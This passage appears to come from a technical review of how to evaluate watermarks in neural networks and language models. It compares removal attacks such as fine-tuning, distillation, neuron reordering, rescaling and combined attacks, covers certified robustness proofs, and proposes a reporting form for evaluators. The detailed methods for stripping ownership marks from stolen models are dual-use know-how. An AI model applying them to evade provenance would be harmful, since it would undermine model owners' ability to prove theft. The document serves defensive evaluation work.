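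Other recent work still resembles the early image-classifier papers. *EditMark* (2025) tests fine-tuning, quantisation, random noise and pruning, and calls all four of them attacks. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) describes quantisation and fine-tuning on public datasets as ways an attacker might try to remove the mark. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) goes further by including a host who filters strange prompts, but assumes the host does not know what form the mark takes.

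Hwang and colleagues developed a gentler design from the French mark. Because an owner can pool many replies, they raise the scores only of green tokens that the model already scores nearly as high as its first choice. They report better text at the same level of detection. Their threat model covers different sampling settings, quantisation, pruning and fine-tuning, so this result concerns robustness. The natural next test would be the 2025 attack that learns which tokens a mark favours. Nasery and Oh, who worked on this design, had also helped develop that attack.

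## Finding the strongest attack and reporting the result

One successful attack shows that a scheme is insecure, but a failed attack shows only that the scheme withstood that attack. Lee and colleagues describe attack results as an upper bound on a watermark's robustness, because someone may later find a stronger attack, and say that only a proof gives a lower bound.

An upper bound can be very loose. On CIFAR-100, Adi's abstract-image mark survived all nine attacks that Lee and colleagues ran, because each one either left the mark readable or lowered the model's accuracy too much. Yet REFIT, which fine-tunes at a high learning rate, had removed the same kind of mark on the same task and lowered accuracy by only 2.4 points. Lee and colleagues gave their attacker 5,000 images from the task, while REFIT's attacker had 10,000 and a large supply of unlabelled images. The nine attacks therefore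 failed at least as much because of the attacker's data and settings as because of the mark's strength.

### The verdicts of the two 2021 comparisons

Lukas and colleagues ran 29 attacks on 11 schemes, and no scheme survived them all. The entangled mark did best on ImageNet, where it was the only mark that no model-editing attack removed. A copying attack did remove it, but lowered the accuracy of the thief's model by three points.

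No single attack removed every mark on both datasets. Transfer learning came closest, but two marks survived it on ImageNet. Lukas and colleagues then combined transfer learning with label smoothing, which trains a model on deliberately uncertain labels. They mixed 70% of the predicted label with 30% of an even spread over all classes, so on a ten-class task "airplane" becomes 73% airplane and 3% each of the other nine. The combination removed all 11 marks on both datasets, so a thief using it does not need to know which scheme the owner used.

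Some earlier attacks had two stages, such as regularisation followed by fine-tuning, but designers had mostly tested attacks one at a time. Results from Lee and colleagues show that testing attacks separately can be misleading. On MNIST, IBM's unrelated-image mark kept 99% recall after fine-tuning alone and almost 100% after copying alone. When the attacker copied the model and then fine-tuned the copy to add a rival mark, the owner's recall fell to 9%. The rival mark also used unrelated images, which probably helped to overwrite the owner's mark.

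An evaluator can't try every combination of attacks, since 29 attacks make 812 ordered pairs even with their settings fixed. The best ones to combine are those that noticeably lower the watermark reading but don't remove the watermark on their own, especially if they work in different ways. Lukas and colleagues found many of these among the attacks that alter inputs or edit the model.

Lee and colleagues tested 11 trigger-set schemes and got equally poor results. When they required 80% recall as proof of ownership, at least two adaptive and two non-adaptive attacks broke each scheme. On its worst dataset, each scheme failed against at least five of the nine attacks. The unrelated-image scheme did best, failing against five, and Adi's did worst, failing against all nine.

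The worst results usually came from an easy dataset. The table totals the results for all 11 schemes, giving 99 scheme-attack combinations per dataset.

| Dataset | Typical accuracy of marked models | Successful attacks, out of 99 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 72 |
| GTSRB | 95% | 67 |
| CIFAR-10 | 93% | 55 |
| TinyImageNet | 78% | 19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72% | 14 |

Lee and colleagues suggest that attacks damage a model more when it has many classes. Task difficulty fits the figures better, since GTSRB has 43 classes and attacks on it still succeeded 67 times. Three schemes, including Adi's, survived every attack on the two hardest datasets. The finding that every scheme is broken therefore depends heavily on easy tasks, at least for an attacker with so little data. Lukas and colleagues removed every mark they tested on ImageNet, which is harder still, but their copying attacks used all the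 training images.

Lee and colleagues also conclude that designers should give all the secret images the same label and choose images that resemble the model's ordinary inputs. Neither measure is enough by itself. Plain fine-tuning removed IBM's watermark, which uses stamped photographs that share one label, on GTSRB and TinyImageNet. It also removed the exponential-weighting watermark, which uses ordinary photographs.

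### Choosing settings as a game

Lukas and colleagues scored each attack by the accuracy of the surrogate model, or zero if the attack failed. They put the scores in a table with a column for each of the owner's settings and a row for each version of an attack. They then treated the choice of settings as a game in which the owner picks a column to keep the score low and the attacker picks a row to make it high.

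Here is a small example with invented numbers:

| | Owner uses setting 1 | Owner uses setting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 90 | 0 |
| Attack B | 0 | 92 |

Lukas and colleagues call their solution a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side would want to change alone. No cell in this table is one:

- With setting 1 and attack A, the owner would switch to setting 2.
- With setting 2 and attack A, the attacker would switch to attack B.
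- With setting 2 and attack B, the owner would switch to setting 1.
- With setting 1 and attack B, the attacker would switch to attack A, which leads back to the start.

The answer therefore depends on who chooses second. If the attacker does, setting 1 leads to a score of 90 and setting 2 to a score of 92, so the owner should choose setting 1 and expect a thief to end up with an unmarked model that is 90% accurate. If the owner could choose a setting after the attacker had committed to an attack, the score would be zero.

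The owner marks the model before anyone steals it, so the attacker moves second. Lukas and colleagues calculated the result for this order of moves. Their method gives a sensible answer even when the table has no equilibrium in fixed choices, although calling that answer an equilibrium is then wrong.

Moving second helps the attacker only if they can find out or guess the setting. Lukas and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the scheme but not its settings, so an owner might hope to gain by keeping the setting secret. In the example, the owner could choose randomly, using setting 1 with probability $p$. Attack A would then score $90p$ on average and attack B $92(1-p)$. The two averages are equal at $p = 92/182$, or about 51%, where either attack scores 45.5 on average and fails about half the time.

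A combined attack can take away most of that benefit. Suppose that running A and then B removes the mark under either setting and leaves the model 88% accurate. An attacker who knew the setting could keep at most 90% accuracy, when the owner had chosen setting 1, so secrecy lowers the attacker's result by no more than two points. Since most schemes have only a few sensible settings, an evaluator should assume that the attacker knows which one the owner chose.

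The scoring is flawed because an owner can lower the attacker's score by damaging their own model. A setting that cuts the marked model's accuracy from 94% to 85% may leave the attacker with 84%, which looks better for the owner than a setting that leaves the attacker with 90%. Before comparing scores, the evaluator should exclude any setting that harms the marked model too much.

A table of this kind also covers only the settings that someone tried. Lukas and colleagues tried three embedding strengths for Uchida's scheme on CIFAR-10 and two on ImageNet, but they ran the regularisation attack at only one strength. The attack removed IBM's stamped-photograph mark on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet, and a different strength might have changed the ImageNet result.

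### Making the search realistic

Designers often used weak attack settings when they first tested their schemes. According to Lee and colleagues, attacks that the designers had already run broke five or six of the 11 schemes (the paper gives both numbers). One scheme's designers had reported that a query filter could not recognise their secret images. Lee and colleagues built a better filter, which classified at least 85% of images correctly on four of the five datasets.

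Random changes to the weights are an especially poor substitute for searching for the most damaging change. *Cert-LAS* (2026), which concerns ownership marks in image generators, compares random changes with changes chosen to damage the mark. For one existing scheme, SleeperMark, a random change had to reach a size of 0.009 before detection dropped noticeably, while a chosen change of 0.0003, thirty times smaller, did significant damage. A test with random noise therefore doesn't show how small a change can damage the mark, although a thief without the key may not find the most damaging one.

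A search can also be unrealistically strong. If the evaluator tries 50 settings and keeps the one with the lowest reading, they have used the key to choose the attack. The evaluator should choose the settings on practice models with other keys, and then attack several fresh marked models once each. If there is only one fresh model and its reading is close to the threshold, a lucky or unlucky run can decide the result.

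The evaluator should decide in advance how much computing the search may use. The computing needed to train a new model is a natural limit for a single run of an attack, but the thief can reuse settings that someone else has found. The report should therefore state separately how much computing it took to find those settings.

### A guarantee for small changes to the weights

A proof can cover every attack of a stated kind, including those that nobody has invented yet. *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (Bansal, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) proves that a trigger-set mark stays readable if the attacker moves the weights less than a certain distance. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the weights.

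The guarantee applies to a special way of reading the mark, which requires the model's file:

1. The owner makes many copies of the suspect model and adds random noise, with standard deviation $\sigma$, to every weight in each copy.
2. The owner measures the trigger-set recall of each noisy copy.
3. The owner takes the median of these recalls as the reading.

Let $\theta$ be the weights of the marked model, and let $h_p(\theta)$ be the recall at percentile $p$ among its noisy copies, so that $h_{50\%}$ is the median. For every change $\delta$ shorter than $\varepsilon$,

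$$h_{50\%}(\theta + \delta) \;\ge\; h_{\Phi(-\varepsilon/\sigma)}(\theta),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If $\varepsilon$ and $\sigma$ are both 1, $\Phi(-1)$ is about 16%. The 16th percentile before the attack is then a floor for the median after it.

This works because the noise added to the weights is normally distributed, and moving the centre of a normal distribution by one standard deviation can raise the probability of an event from 16% to at most 50%. If recall is below some level in 16% of the noisy copies before an attack that moves the weights that far, it can be below that level in at most half of them afterwards, so the median recall does not fall below that level.

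Bansal and colleagues trained the models with added noise so that the secret labels would survive it, and estimated the percentiles from 10,000 noisy copies. The table shows their results for stamped photographs on CIFAR-10, and its last column gives the accuracy of the worst model they could find within each distance.

| Distance moved | Guaranteed recall | Worst accuracy found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 100% | 80.5% |
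| 0.8 | 93% | 76.2% |
| 1.0 | 51% | 67.1% |
| 1.2 | 5% | 56.1% |

The mark lowered the model's accuracy from 89.3% to 86.0%. With stronger noise, the guaranteed recall at a distance of 1 rose to 98%, but accuracy fell to 84.2%.

Ordinary training soon moves the weights beyond these distances. Fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.0001 moved them by 2.85 in the first epoch. At a rate of 0.001, they moved by 19.93 in the first epoch and by 45.73 after ten epochs. A thief looks for useful models, and fine-tuning produces them at distances much greater than 1.8. Bansal and colleagues argue that guarantees beyond 1.8 are pointless because they found a model at that distance with only 8.4% accuracy, but this shows only that some models that far away are useless.

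The watermark often survived beyond the guaranteed distance. On CIFAR-10, the median reading was still 100% after 50 epochs of fine-tuning at either learning rate. But distillation with strong regularisation reduced the reading to 0% on all three datasets tested. Replacing and retraining only the last layer also reduced it to 0% and slightly improved the model's accuracy. This took 32 seconds, whereas training the model from scratch took about an hour.

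In the last-layer test, the owner could still read the mark through ordinary queries, with 100% recall. Bansal and colleagues emphasise that none of the 11 attacks in this set defeated both readings within an hour. However, the guarantee covers only the median reading, and an owner who plans to use whichever reading works must count the false alarms from both. The proof does not cover false alarms. It assumes that high recall is evidence of ownership, so the owner still has to take the same readings from unmarked models.

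### Moving far without changing the model

The two-neuron network used earlier to explain reordering shows another reason why distance is a poor limit on an attacker. The projections of its outgoing weights $(3, 1)$ onto the secret rows $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 2)$ are 2 and $-1$, which read as the bits 10.

For this mark, a guarantee takes one line of geometry. To flip a bit, the attacker must move the weights at least as far as the point where its projection becomes zero. That distance is the size of the projection divided by the length of the secret row:

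$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 1.41 \quad \text{for the first bit}, \qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 0.45 \quad \text{for the second.}$$

No change shorter than 0.45 can flip either bit. But swapping the two neurons changes the outgoing weights to $(1, 3)$, a distance of $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.83. This flips both bits, and the network still gives the same output for every input. The proof is correct, but it doesn't cover this attack because the distance is greater than 0.45.

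In a real layer, the distance is usually much larger. If the neurons have little in common, reordering them moves the weights by about $\sqrt{2}$ times the norm of the full weight vector. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* calls an attacker who makes small changes to the weights more realistic than one who may use any network up to a certain size. But reordering and fine-tuning are both realistic attacks, and neither stays close to the original weights.

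Bansal and colleagues' watermark survives reordering of the neurons, although their guarantee doesn't cover it. They read the watermark from the model's behaviour and add noise of the same strength to every weight, so the order of the neurons makes no difference. When they tested shuffling, recall stayed at 100%.

Rescaling could be more dangerous for this mark. If an attacker divides one layer's weights by 100 and multiplies the next layer's by 100 to compensate, noise of the usual strength will be far too large for the shrunken weights, and the noisy copies may lose the secret labels. The 11 attacks did not include rescaling. An evaluator should try it and check whether the owner can restore the original scale before reading the mark.

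### A guarantee based on what the attacker doesn't know

The proof in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) relies on the attacker's uncertainty about the original model. The method watermarks text generated by models whose weights are public. The last layer of a language model gives every token a score, which can include a fixed number called a bias. The owner adds a secret random number, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\varepsilon$, to each token's bias. Tokens whose bias increased then appear slightly more often.

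An owner with the suspect file subtracts the original biases from the suspect ones, multiplies each difference by the secret number added to that token's bias, and adds up the products. For $n$ tokens, the sum is about $\varepsilon^2 n$ if the mark is intact and about zero if the suspect biases are unrelated to the mark. An owner with only text adds up the secret numbers for the distinct tokens in it.

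To remove the mark from the weights, the attacker has to move the biases back towards their original values without knowing the direction. A step chosen without the key typically moves them only about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of its length towards those values. Christ and colleagues prove that removal takes a change of order $\varepsilon n / \sqrt{\log n}$, while embedding the mark took one of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. With $n = 50{,}000$ tokens, the attacker has to move the biases roughly 60 times as far as the owner did, up to a constant factor.

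The proof assumes that, from the attacker's point of view, the original biases are normally distributed around the marked ones. An attacker who has an earlier unmarked release knows much more than this. Language models also commonly have no output biases, and an attacker who knows this was true of the original model can recover it exactly by setting all the marked biases to zero.

The proof also measures harm to the model by how far the biases move, which brings back the problem with reordering. Adding the same number to every bias moves them a long way but changes no probability, because only the differences between scores matter. The weight detector rejects any model too far from the marked one, and with 50,000 tokens and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, adding 30 to every bias is enough to cause a rejection, although the model writes the same text. The owner can prevent this by subtracting the average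 bias before the check.

For marks read from text, the proof covers only attackers who change the last layer's biases, not those who fine-tune the whole model. The proof also needs varied text. Christ and colleagues show that the chance of missing the mark is at most $e^{-\varepsilon^4 T}$ for a text with $T$ different tokens. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, this limit is 44% for 100 different tokens and 1% for about 570. Most responses in their experiments had fewer than 100 different tokens.

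The experiments used two OPT models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion weights, and responses of about 300 tokens. On the smaller model, the owner detected the mark in at least 80% of responses when $\varepsilon$ was 0.5 or more. On the larger model, the attacker added random noise to the biases. When the noise was as strong as the mark, detection stayed above 80% for $\varepsilon$ of at least 0.6. When the noise was twice as strong and $\varepsilon$ was 1, the owner still detected the mark in at least half the responses. But another language model rated the writing in that case at zero out of 100, compared with 60 for unmarked text.

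Random noise is a reasonable test if the attacker knows as little as the proof assumes. The evaluator still has to test that assumption, for instance by estimating the original biases from a related model or by fine-tuning all the weights.

### A form for reporting the result

Lukas et al. and Lee et al. both end with advice for evaluators. Lukas et al. ask evaluators to report the data and labels the attacker used, the method for setting the threshold, all settings, the accuracy of each class, and running times relative to training. Lee et al. ask them to use every strong attack known at the time, along with adaptive versions, to search carefully for settings, and to test rival ownership claims only after trying to remove the owner's mark. Both want more varied datasets. For image classifiers, Lukas et al. recommend a small dataset, one with large images, and one with many classes. ImageNet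 can serve as the last two.

The form below combines this advice. Its last column gives a failure from the tests described earlier that each entry would have exposed.

| Item | What to report | What it would have exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Access to the model, and knowledge of the method, settings and key | FedTracker's mark kept 95% of its bits under ordinary fine-tuning but only 49% against someone who knew which kind of layer held it |
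| Threshold and false-alarm rate | The reading itself, how the threshold was set, and readings from unmarked models | Some unmarked models could have passed the ChainMarks test with 12 matches out of 100 |
| Accuracy loss | Accuracy before and after, overall and for each class | In MPAI's trials, a weight mark "survived" 2-bit quantisation in a model that was about as good as guessing |
| Data | Number, source and labels of the attacker's examples | Most marks survived copying with pictures from another source, but not with pictures from the task |
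| Computing | Time for the attack as a share of training from scratch, and time spent on finding settings | One scheme dismissed distillation as too expensive, but transfer learning on ImageNet took under a quarter of the training time |
| Attacks and settings | Every attack and combination tried, including failures, with the range of strengths | VoteMark kept 98% of its bits when the attacker's overwriting was weak and 57% when it was strong |
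| Adaptive attacks | How the attacker used knowledge of the scheme | Recall for unrelated images on CIFAR-10 fell from 99% after plain fine-tuning to 17% after fine-tuning with imitations |
| Datasets | Results for each task and network, without averaging | After fine-tuning, IBM's noise mark had 99% recall on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on TinyImageNet |

Some entries require work that the designers left undone. *OpenStamp*, for example, lists detection with statistical guarantees as future research, so anyone evaluating that watermark would have to measure its false-alarm rate on a large amount of unmarked text.

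Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González's paper on their data-free attack against FedTracker would fill most of this form, including a test in which participants had very different kinds of images. Three entries would be incomplete because the paper does not state a decision threshold, give accuracy for individual classes, or compare the attack's running time with that of training, although it does report 2,000 optimisation steps for each batch of 16 generated images.

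The missing details barely weaken this result, because the mark is unreadable and the model still works. The missing running time would matter much more if the mark had survived, because a reader could not tell whether the attacker had stopped too early.
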